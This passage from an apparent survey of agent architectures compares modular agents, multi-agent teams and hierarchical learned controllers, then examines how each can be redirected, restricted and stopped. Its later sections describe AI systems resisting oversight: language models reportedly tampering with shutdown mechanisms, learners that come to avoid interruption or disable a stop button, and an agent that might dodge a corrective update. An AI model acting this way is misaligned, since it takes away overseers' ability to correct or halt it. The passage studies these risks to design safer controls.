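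The result resembles a hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller whose designers trained the lower level first. The two levels also work at different rates. For one web-search test, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement gives a limit of 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each subagent. But the subagents have their own loops and memories, so the swarm is also a multi-agent system. Classifying it under only one family would leave out either the trained delegation or the separate memories.

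The current version runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, and can use up to 300 subagents, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* help page. The page still describes a design in which only the orchestrator learns. Users can edit its instructions, but the *Kimi K3* announcement warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and advises developers to write explicit limits into its instructions.

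### Other ways to train part of a team

The puppeteer, which Yufan Dang, Chen Qian and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses which agent acts next instead of creating a group to work in parallel. Each agent, or "puppet", combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as criticising the current answer, or a tool, such as web search. The researchers train the puppeteer with reinforcement learning and leave the puppets' models unchanged.

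The puppeteer's reward combines the quality of the answer with a penalty for computation, so calling a useless puppet lowers the reward. Kimi's published reward has no such penalty. With training, the puppeteer tended to call a smaller group of puppets repeatedly.

The researchers call this a multi-agent system, but the puppets take turns working on a shared state. If a puppet keeps no private state between turns and doesn't run its own loop, it is closer to a module than to an agent. In that case, the puppeteer resembles the early robot controllers in which a learned gate chose among fixed behaviours.

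Developers can also train the helpers and leave the main model unchanged. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes a search subagent called QAgent, whose later training stage uses the reward

$$R = \mathbb{I}\left[G_{\text{frozen}}(q, D_{\text{agent}}) = a_{\text{correct}}\right].$$

The subagent, QAgent, finds documents $D_{\text{agent}}$ for question $q$, and the unchanged main model $G_{\text{frozen}}$ uses them to answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's feudal worker, QAgent is rewarded only if the whole system succeeds, so a good search may receive a reward of 0 when the main model misreads the documents.

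### Robots with a slow and a fast level

Many recent robots combine a model that interprets instructions with a faster one that moves the body. This resembles a hierarchical reinforcement-learning controller, but the two models may communicate in text, and much of their training may involve imitating people rather than learning from reward.

Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind introduced in September 2025, uses text to pass instructions from one model to another. The first, Gemini Robotics-ER, interprets the scene, plans the task and can call tools such as web search. It sends each step in ordinary language to the second, which turns camera images and instructions into movement and can write out some reasoning before it moves. In one of Google's examples, a robot sorts rubbish after the planning model has looked up the local recycling rules. If the planner got the rules wrong, a person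 could spot the mistake by reading its instructions, such as one to put a can in the recycling bin.

This is close to a modular agent with a learned executor. The motor model repeatedly observes and acts, so it could count as a second agent if it also kept its own memory between instructions.

Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in February 2025, has two levels connected by a vector of numbers. A vision-language model running 7 to 9 times a second compresses its interpretation of the scene and the command into this vector. A smaller network uses the vector and the camera images to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two networks together to imitate about 500 hours of human teleoperation. The vector therefore encodes whatever helped the smaller network copy the demonstrations, and an engineer who records it can't read it as an instruction.

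Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third level that keeps the robot balanced and coordinates its whole body 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this level on human movement, using reinforcement learning in simulation, so the reward shaped how the robot carries out a movement. The levels above still choose what to do. Helix 02 is a hierarchy of learned controllers, but it doesn't fit the stricter definition in which an upper level learns from reward to choose subgoals or skills.

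### Fixed workflows

Agentless, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, repairs software with a fixed workflow in which the model never chooses the next stage. The model is used to find the likely location of a fault and write several possible repairs, and tests then help select one. Barbaste and colleagues note that this approach was competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults.

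Agentless contains no agents by the first test, however many times it calls a model. Its intermediate results are readable and its goal is partly in the fault report, but changing the procedure means editing the program or its prompts. It doesn't belong to any of the three families.

Fixed workflows are common in business. In the conference talks that Su and colleagues analysed, companies often used tightly controlled workflows for end-to-end automation and gave interactive assistants more freedom. Many encoded a business process as a graph with no cycles, in which fixed prompts determined the steps, tools and order.

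A workflow built as a graph isn't necessarily fixed. Rasheed and colleagues describe graph-based toolkits, such as LangGraph, in which a node can be either a simple task or an entire agent. ArcticSwarm also combines fixed steps with agents' decisions. Its orchestrator can choose what to research, but the harness adds the tool for sending the final report only at a set point in the procedure. A developer can fix the steps that matter most and let agents decide the rest.

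### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, calls an agent swarm "hierarchical" because one orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents and combines their results. "Hierarchical" here describes who directs whom, as in the taxonomy by Rasheed and colleagues. A developer can build such a system with prompts alone.

In reinforcement learning, a "hierarchical" controller has levels that learn from reward and work at different time scales. The levels don't need named roles or language models.

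The two kinds of hierarchy also leave different records. When an orchestrator in *SwarmBench* creates a subagent, it specifies the subagent's role, model, tools and subtask prompt. A log of these choices might show that it gave worker 2 a map and told it to look for item B in aisle 7. The log of a learned controller might show only that it chose option 3 (estimated value −5.1) over option 1 (−5.4).

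The orchestrator's log is much easier to read than the controller's numbers, but any reason recorded in it may not be what caused the choice. If the controller always picks the option with the highest value, its numbers determine the choice. Engineers can check that calculation exactly and still not know what option 3 does or why training gave it that value.

Kimi's swarm is hierarchical in both senses, because its orchestrator directs other agents and learned to do so from reward. The log can show what the orchestrator asked each subagent to do. An investigator who wanted to know why it created eight subagents instead of three would have only the text it wrote and the weights that produced that text, with no list of option values to compare.

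## Does the architecture change how well the task is done?

Architecture can change results a great deal, but a design that improves them on one task can worsen them on another. Kim and colleagues tested this for language-model agents by comparing a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design had the same tools and task prompts, and the researchers tried to give each the same amount of computation.

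### Where teams gained and lost

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
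| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent. On Finance-Agent, for example, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, a rise of 28 percentage points. On the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. Results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, ranged from 2% better to 19% worse. The researchers used only 20 tasks from each of the last two benchmarks, so small differences could be due to chance.

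The traces suggest why the results vary so much. The financial questions split into parts that agents could research at the same time, such as news, company filings and the effect on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't split this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

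Banu (2026) illustrates both situations with invented figures in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*. In the first, a bug fix takes three steps of 100 tokens each, so a single agent uses 300. If three agents do one step each, there are two hand-offs. Each hand-off takes 25 tokens to write and another 20 for the receiver to reconstruct the missing context, so the team uses 390 tokens for the same result. In the second, a company needs three separate reviews of a supplier, each taking 8 minutes. One agent needs 24 minutes, while a team needs 10, including 2 minutes to assign the work and combine the results.

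The computation was probably less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. They report matching the designs at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, with almost the same overall success rate, so the teams must have used more tokens. This imbalance would tend to favour the teams, which makes their losses on PlanCraft more convincing and their gains on Finance-Agent less so.

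### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, covering the model's general ability, the task and the design. Two of the terms combine to give

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P_{SA})\,\log(1+n),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $P_{SA}$ is the single agent's success rate, with both factors rescaled to have a mean of 0. The bracket reaches zero when $P_{SA}$ is about 0.17 on this scale, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Above that, these terms predict that extra agents make the results worse.

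This is a useful rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers call it their most robust finding because the coefficient for single-agent success remains significant ($p = 0.004$) after they adjust for similarities among results from the same benchmark. But that coefficient is positive and only reflects that teams also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The coefficient for diminishing returns, −0.236, is not significant after the same adjustment ($p = 0.105$). The true value of the 0.040 estimate could also easily be zero, so the threshold's exact position is uncertain.

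The rule has better support from the two smaller benchmarks, where it held for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairings. WorkBench is an exception, since decentralised teams did slightly better even though single agents already succeeded on 62.9% of the tasks.

### Choosing a design in advance

The equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it. This is modest, and the measures of coordination add little, since an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full equation reached 0.513 on the first four benchmarks alone, so it became less accurate as the tasks became more varied.

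Even so, Kim and colleagues report that the equation picks the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a model based on capability alone. The equation can predict scores poorly and still choose well because choosing only requires ranking the designs correctly. If it predicts 60% for a centralised team and 50% for a single agent, and the real figures are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high, but it still correctly picks the centralised team.

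The 87% applies only to benchmarks that were already in the data. When the researchers tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation ranked the hybrid team first for all three, but another kind of team did better each time. It also predicted that a single Gemini 3.0 Flash agent would succeed 52.1% of the time, but the actual figure was 34%. With all three models, the best team beat the single agent by 3 to 14 percentage points. A developer with a new task or model would probably learn more from a small trial than from the equation.

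### What does "17.2 times" measure?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average. A team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

The table shows the averages for each design. Overhead is the number of extra turns compared with a single agent, and the relative failure rates are calculated from the success rates.

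| Design | Turns | Overhead | Success rate | Relative failure rate | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column measures extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. The researchers estimate it from the tokens in the execution traces. It can be very large because one mistake can lead to any amount of further work. The definition doesn't fit the highest value well. That value belongs to the independent agents, which don't communicate and for which the paper records no coordination failures. The researchers explain that these agents duplicate errors and have no chance to correct them.

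The paper's much smaller figure of 4.6% is the relative rise in the factual error rate when agents work independently. If a single agent's rate were 20%, an independent team's would be 20.9%. In teams where an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, the rate fell by an average of 22.7%. The factual error rate is more useful than the 17.2 figure for estimating how many mistakes will reach the user. Trace-level amplification had no significant direct effect on success once the equation included the other coordination measures.

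Banu derives a limit for another quantity, the probability that a team's result is wrong divided by the probability that one agent's result is wrong. He assumes that $n$ agents handle separate subtasks, that each errs independently with probability $p$, and that one uncorrected error spoils the whole result. The amplification is then

$$A = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \leq n.$$

If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the errors, the limit falls to $n(1-d)$. With three workers and an error rate of 10%, amplification is 2.71 without a reviewer and about 1.43 with one who catches half the errors.

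Kim and colleagues used teams of three in their main tests, and Banu's limit for a team of that size is 3. The measured 17.2 can exceed this limit because it represents extra work, while the limit concerns the probability of a wrong result. Banu warns against using the 17.2 and 4.4 to estimate $n$ or $d$.

### Ten hand-offs

Errors can build up along a chain even when every agent is reliable. Suppose a warehouse order passes through ten hand-offs, each correct 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the chance that all ten are correct is $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. About 18% of orders therefore go wrong, compared with 2% for a single hand-off.

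Now suppose a checker after each hand-off corrects half the errors without rejecting any correct work. The error rate per hand-off falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of a correct order rises to $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. A single check at the end that corrected half the faulty orders would do about as well, but someone would then have to redo any work that relied on the error.

Assuming that errors are independent makes a limited difference to the success rate when there is no checker. If each hand-off is still correct 98% of the time, the success rate must lie between 80%, when no two errors affect the same order, and 98%, when all the errors fall on the same orders. The assumption matters more when there is a checker, because a checker that runs on the same model as the worker may accept a mistake for the same reason the worker made it.

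*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, suggests that larger models may make this worse because their explanations are more persuasive, so later agents are more likely to defer to earlier ones. The researchers observed near-total agreement and almost no error correction among large models, while small models stayed more independent. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since checking did reduce factual errors in Kim and colleagues' tests. Still, it is a good reason to measure how many errors a checker catches instead of assuming a rate.

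Developers can also measure how each agent responds to faulty input. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes REPA, a model that combines these measurements to predict how errors spread through a whole workflow. The paper's experiments support using REPA to compare how strongly errors spread.

### One strong agent against a team

Anthropic's multi-agent research system probably had the advantage of using more tokens than the single agent it was compared with. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a test that removed this advantage by fixing the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. On questions that required combining several facts, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs, including debates and teams that divided the question into subtasks. The result held for models from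 the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families, except when the single agent made sufficiently poor use of its context. That exception fits Anthropic's argument for separate context windows.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one agent that performed all the roles of a team in a single conversation did as well as teams whose agents all ran on the same model. It also cost less to run because it could reuse the stored processing of earlier text.

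A single agent can't reproduce a team of different models in this way, because different models can't share that stored processing. Such teams might combine different strengths, but the early evidence is not encouraging. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones averaged 2.0 points above. Nearly all the mixtures paired a strong and a weak model from the same company, so they hardly test whether models with different strengths complement each other.

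Adding agents often brings diminishing returns. In the same study, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. But *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a design, ScaleMAS, whose performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Its agents publish what they find instead of receiving subtasks from an orchestrator, and the design limits how much each agent has to read. As the group grew, agents increasingly answered by combining evidence that others had found.

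ScaleMAS also tolerates a broken agent. When the researchers gave a group of seven working agents an eighth that returned only error messages, the group still scored 19.4%, the same as without it. This score is far below the 45% threshold, so the gains from adding agents don't contradict Kim and colleagues' rule. Some of these gains probably come from the extra searching a larger group can do.

### Hierarchical against flat reinforcement learning

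Researchers also compare hierarchical reinforcement-learning controllers with flat ones, which use a single policy to choose every action. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) tested controllers that learn only from recorded data. In giant mazes with routes thousands of steps long, the flat methods failed almost completely. The paper's hierarchical method, HiQC, made its largest gains on these long routes.

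Long routes are difficult because the controller has to carry information about the reward back from the goal through a series of value updates. If each update covers one step, a route of 3,000 steps needs 3,000 successive updates, and errors can build up. If each update covers five steps, as in HiQC's lower level on some tasks, 600 are enough. The researchers caution that HiQC's leading average score doesn't mean it is better at every kind of task.

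*Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of a hierarchical and a flat controller on a search task. The hierarchical controller had a 50.9% success rate at finding targets, compared with 28.7% for the flat one, and covered 20.0% of the search area, compared with 9.6%. The comparison used only one task and 1,000 training episodes, so it is weak evidence on its own.

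A controller may need the hierarchy only during training. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes hierarchical methods as significantly better than flat ones at learning to reach goals from recordings, but distils the hierarchy into a flat policy. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) cites another method, SAW, that gives a flat policy the benefits of hierarchy without a separate subgoal generator. It explains this by saying that hierarchy helps mainly by structuring exploration and learning.

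This partly agrees with Nachum and colleagues, who traced most of the benefit to exploration. But exploration can't explain the maze results, because a controller that learns only from recordings doesn't explore. Easier learning over long distances is a more likely cause.

### Has anyone tested all three families together?

None of these studies tests all three families on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues compare single language-model agents with teams of them, and the reinforcement-learning studies compare trained controllers with each other.

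Rasheed and colleagues came closest to comparing the three families directly. They ran 22 toolkits for single agents, teams and modular designs on the same three sets of reasoning questions, all using GPT-5.2. None of the toolkits was a trained hierarchical controller. More than half the toolkits, from four of the five architectural categories, had average scores within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

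The weaker results came mainly from faults in how the toolkits managed memory and repeated calls. Camel ran for 11 days without finishing one benchmark because its context kept growing. Upsonic cost $1,434 in a day, largely because it kept retrying when it failed to extract an answer. Both the best and some of the worst toolkits were role-based multi-agent designs, so the category was a poor guide to performance.

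Architecture has little chance to help with these questions, because answering them doesn't require interacting with an environment. The leading toolkits scored only about 44% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to the model's weakness in multi-step arithmetic. Another possible cause is that the outputs were usually very short, which left little room for written working.

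A fair test of all three families would need a task that both language models and trained controllers can attempt, such as a simulated warehouse that also describes each robot's view in text. The researchers would have to decide how to count the controller's training against the computation that a language model uses on every order. The controller's average computation per order could look very high after ten orders and very low after a million, because the training is spread over all the orders.

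## Where can each kind of system be redirected or stopped?

At ten to twelve, the shift manager notices that item C is not on its way to the packing table. She could change the goal and send the box with only A and B, forbid the system to seal the box, make it wait for her approval before sealing, or stop the run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. For a language-model agent, that means putting them in the harness or the operating system, so that they work regardless of what text the model produces.

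### Changing the goal

A modular agent is usually the easiest to redirect because its goal is a record that someone can edit, but the edit has no effect until the agent rereads the record. Nowaczyk recommends a policy that sets how often, and after which signals, the agent reconsiders its plan. A robot that reconsiders only when a step fails might still fetch C several minutes after the manager dropped it from the order. The harness must also keep the new goal when it summarizes a long conversation. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Mistral Vibe does this by putting the user's earlier messages back beside each summary.

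In a multi-agent system with an orchestrator, the manager can give the new goal to the orchestrator alone. The orchestrator then has to revise the subtasks it has already handed out, but it may be unable to do so until the workers finish, a limitation Anthropic described in its research system. Among the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, Mistral Vibe's main agent also waits for its subagent to return, whereas Codex has tools for messaging or interrupting a subagent while it works.

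The orchestrator is a convenient point of control but also a single point of failure. If it misinterprets the new goal, every subtask it writes afterwards may be wrong. If it crashes, the manager may have no way to reach the workers.

Without an orchestrator, the new goal must reach every agent. If each message independently has a 99% chance of arriving, the chance that all the agents in a team of 50 receive the goal is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The sender therefore needs a list of the agents and a confirmation from each one. Until the last confirmation arrives, some carts may be filling the old order while others fill the new one.

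A hierarchical controller can accept a new goal immediately if its upper level takes the goal as an input and its training covered similar goals. If the goal was defined only by the reward, someone has to retrain the controller. The hierarchy can reduce the retraining needed, because a new upper level can reuse skills such as "fetch A". In the meantime, a person who knows what each skill does can choose the skills directly.

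Retraining raises a further problem if the agent can influence whether the update happens. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests this in a small grid world where an agent earns reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The aim was an agent that would not change its behaviour because of the coming update, for example by avoiding the supervised fruit. The paper's method came closest to this, although giving the agent a large reward for updates worked about as well. The test is much simpler than a warehouse, but it shows that designers can train an agent to accept a new goal as well as to do its original task.

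### Removing skills and shielding actions

If a hierarchical controller chooses from a list of options, an engineer can delete one, and the upper level then picks the best of those that remain. The engineer can also narrow an option's starting set $I$ so that the option can't begin in certain states, or set its ending probability $\beta(s)$ to 1 in states where it should stop early.

Forbidding a skill in these ways may not forbid the action itself. Deleting "drive through aisle 3" doesn't keep the robot out of aisle 3 if "fetch B" also goes that way. With learned options, the engineer first has to find out what each one does. A controller such as Helix, whose upper level sends a vector of numbers, has no list of skills to edit.

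A shield limits or corrects a learner's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice. The other checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

To build a shield, designers write a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. It finds the set $W$ of situations from which the controller can always keep to the rule. In situation $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows the actions

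$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next situation.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again. From 93 litres, the level would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. The shield acts while the level is still safe, whereas an alarm at 100 litres would sound only after the limit had been reached.

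The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If a faulty valve let in 5 litres a second, the tank could overflow despite the shield. If the shield works by replacing unsafe actions, designers must also keep it on after training, because the learned policy may still choose them.

A replacing shield can be added to a finished controller without changing its networks, so it is well suited to a lower level that nobody can interpret. A shield placed at the motor commands covers every skill, whereas one that filtered only the upper level's choices would need a model of everything each skill might do.

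### Restricting an agent's tools

Designers usually limit what a modular agent can do by restricting its tools. A typed tool accepts only certain kinds of argument, so a driving tool with a limit of 1 metre per second can reject a request for 3. In Nowaczyk's vehicle-fleet example, some tools can only read sensor data, others can only run simulations, and those that affect a vehicle accept only capped, reversible commands. Alenezi adds that every action with an outside effect should pass through a policy gateway, so that the model never calls a tool directly.

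A prohibition in the prompt is not enough to stop an agent, as OpenCode's unenforced rule about unread files showed. Coding agents differ greatly in what their code enforces. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex has a file of rules, each of which allows a type of command, forbids it or requires approval. Rules can include examples of commands they should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. Codex also has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network connections that commands can reach. These limits apply even to harmful commands that the rules fail to match.

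| System | Operating-system sandbox | Other limits on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Built in | Command rules; a model that reviews risky commands |
| Gemini CLI | Built in | Four approval modes; separate policies for each mode |
| Claude Code | Optional | Three layers of permission checks |
| Hermes | None when run locally | Fixed list of forbidden commands; pattern checks |
| OpenCode | None | Permission rules based on each command's structure |
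| Pi | None by default | Asks whether to trust a project's extensions and settings |

Large systems don't necessarily have sandboxes. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and leaves isolation to the container or remote machine a user may choose to run it on. But it always refuses a dozen types of destructive command, such as formatting a disk, even when the user has turned on automatic approval. Pi's developers leave out a built-in sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The warning is reasonable, but users then have to add protection themselves. Without an extension, Pi's tools run with all the permissions of the person who started it.

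### What should a subagent inherit?

A restriction on one agent achieves little if that agent can start another without it. A safe rule is to let delegation reduce permissions but never add any. If $P$ is the set of actions the parent may take and $R$ is the set its subagent's role needs, the subagent should receive at most $P \cap R$. Suppose the parent can read stock records and move carts, and it starts a subagent to check prices, which requires reading stock records and using the web. The subagent should get only read access to the stock records, and the parent should ask a person if the job can't be done without the web.

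Hermes nearly follows this rule. Barbaste and colleagues report that it gives a subagent only tools that the parent also has, then removes six more, including those for starting further agents and writing to long-term memory. A Codex subagent inherits its parent's sandbox and command rules. In Mistral Vibe, the main agent can delegate only to profiles marked for that purpose, and the only such profile at present is for exploring code.

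In OpenCode, a subagent inherits its parent's prohibitions but not its permissions, so it cannot do what its parent was explicitly forbidden to do. The subagent's own settings determine everything else, so someone has to check those too.

Claude Code's coordinator mode limits workers to a list of 16 tools. Workers can still do harm, because the list includes file editing and the command line. Even a short list can allow a wide range of actions if one of the tools is general.

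Peer agents have no parent to set their limits, so each agent's harness has to enforce its own limits, and the agents' owners have to agree on what a request from another agent can authorise. Syed and colleagues list confusion over authority as a problem even in teams with a hierarchy.

### Waiting for approval

A harness can hold a tool call until a person accepts or rejects it. Barbaste and colleagues describe four modes in Gemini CLI. The planning mode is read-only, the default requires approval for individual tool calls, another approves file edits automatically but still requires approval for shell commands, and the last approves everything. One setting therefore determines whether a person closely supervises the product or it runs without any approvals.

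When a command would need the user's consent, Codex can instead have a separate model session review the exact action. If the reviewer times out or gives an unreadable answer, Codex treats the command as rejected. OpenHands asks the agent to rate the risk of its own actions, which is weak protection when used alone because the same misunderstanding could affect both the action and the rating. OpenHands can also combine this rating with those of other analysers, including fixed rules, and use the most cautious result.

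One approval may also cover many later actions. Mistral Vibe keeps "always allow" decisions from one session to the next. OpenCode tries to limit the scope of such approvals, so that permission to run one Git command, such as a commit, does not extend to all the others. A manager who approves "book this courier" needs to know whether she has approved one booking or every future one.

In a multi-agent system, the harness must also get each approval request to someone who can answer it. Claude Code's background subagents can't open a dialogue with the user, so the harness denies any action that requires one. This is safe, but it can leave a subtask unfinished.

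Checking agents separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose three agents share a budget of £100, and each asks to spend £40. Each request is within the budget, but together they come to £120. The approval system needs to keep a shared running total and reserve the money when it approves each request. Even then, Syed and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, so the number of requests matters too.

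Approval is harder to add to a hierarchical controller because the controller acts so quickly. A person can't approve a drone command every 0.03 seconds, or even one skill a second. A person could approve "fetch B" if the skill takes several minutes and its name accurately describes what the robot will do. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits for approval, which is easier for a warehouse cart that can stand still than for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

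### Stopping the run

To stop a modular agent, the harness must end the loop and any command that is still running. This should work regardless of what the model outputs. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that some language models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

Ending the loop does not undo what the agent has already done. If it has booked a courier but not packed the box, the courier will still come. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing such effects when necessary. A harness can reverse some changes to files automatically. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode records the state of a project's files at each step and can restore both the files and the conversation. Pi can return to an earlier point in the conversation, but it leaves the files as they are.

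Stopping a multi-agent system requires knowing which agents are running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every process an agent starts or delegates, and for a procedure to resume safely if the stop proves unnecessary. In Claude Code, stopping a subagent leaves its parent running, but stopping a parent also stops its subagents. Smith's contract net similarly passed cancellations down to subcontractors.

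A stop signal works only if the orchestrator can still send it. Designers can protect against a crashed orchestrator by giving each worker permission to run for a limited time, say 30 seconds, which the orchestrator must keep renewing. A worker whose permission expires stops by itself. However, a brief network fault can also halt a healthy team.

A sudden stop can leave the agents' work inconsistent. Cart 1 may have A in its basket while the stock record still lists A on the shelf, and cart 2 may be blocking an aisle. Someone has to correct the record and clear the aisle before another team can use them. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends slowing or pausing an agent, then isolating it, and finally terminating it. With these options, the manager may be able to let the carts reach a safe place before shutting them down.

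A robot may need a skill to stop safely. Helix 02 uses its lowest level to keep the robot balanced, so switching off every level at once could make it fall. It would be safer to stop the levels that choose what to do and leave the lowest level running until the robot is stable.

### Can a controller learn to avoid being stopped?

A controller that keeps learning while in use may also learn from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If we ignore the time each job takes, a trip outside therefore earns an average reward of 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want it to fetch boxes. A learner might also learn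 to disable its stop button because it earns more reward afterwards.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if the interruptions cause no lasting bias. It should eventually choose its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left(1-\theta_t I(s)\right)\pi(a \mid s).$$

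Here $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as "stop all movement". In the simplest case, $I(s)$ is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the button works at step $t$.

Whether the robot learns a bias depends on how it updates its values. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, once the robot is outside, carrying a box has a value of 1 and shutting down has a value of 0. *Q-learning* updates from the best next action, so its target for going outside is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ however often people intervene, which stays above the 0.6 for sorting. *Sarsa*, a similar method, updates from the action the robot actually takes next. If half the trips are interrupted, its targets average 0.45, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible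 and Sarsa is not. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible by updating from an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one forced on it.

The proof for these methods requires finitely many states, bounded rewards and a robot that can get from any state to any other. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state, however long it runs. Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so the button can't always work while the robot is learning. In one of the paper's schedules, the robot obeys a press at step $t$ with probability $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, the robot would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller $c$ reduces this but leaves less room for exploration. Engineers can avoid the trade-off by freezing the policy after training, because a robot that no longer learns can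 obey every press.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in this sense. This gap matters because developers commonly use such methods to train robot controllers and language models.

Hierarchical controllers need extra care. If a person cuts "fetch B" short, an upper level that updates only when an option ends will include the interruption in that option's result. It may then learn to avoid the option, even though it uses Q-learning. The version by Sutton and colleagues that updates after every action should be less vulnerable, but the 2016 proof doesn't cover controllers with two learning levels.

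Several learners can develop the bias together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when it snows. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this.

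For teams, the paper instead requires that interruptions not affect what an agent learns from a given experience. Q-learning meets this standard if the agents explore enough and each learns the value of the team's joint actions. Agents that learn only about their own actions do not meet it unless they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their training.

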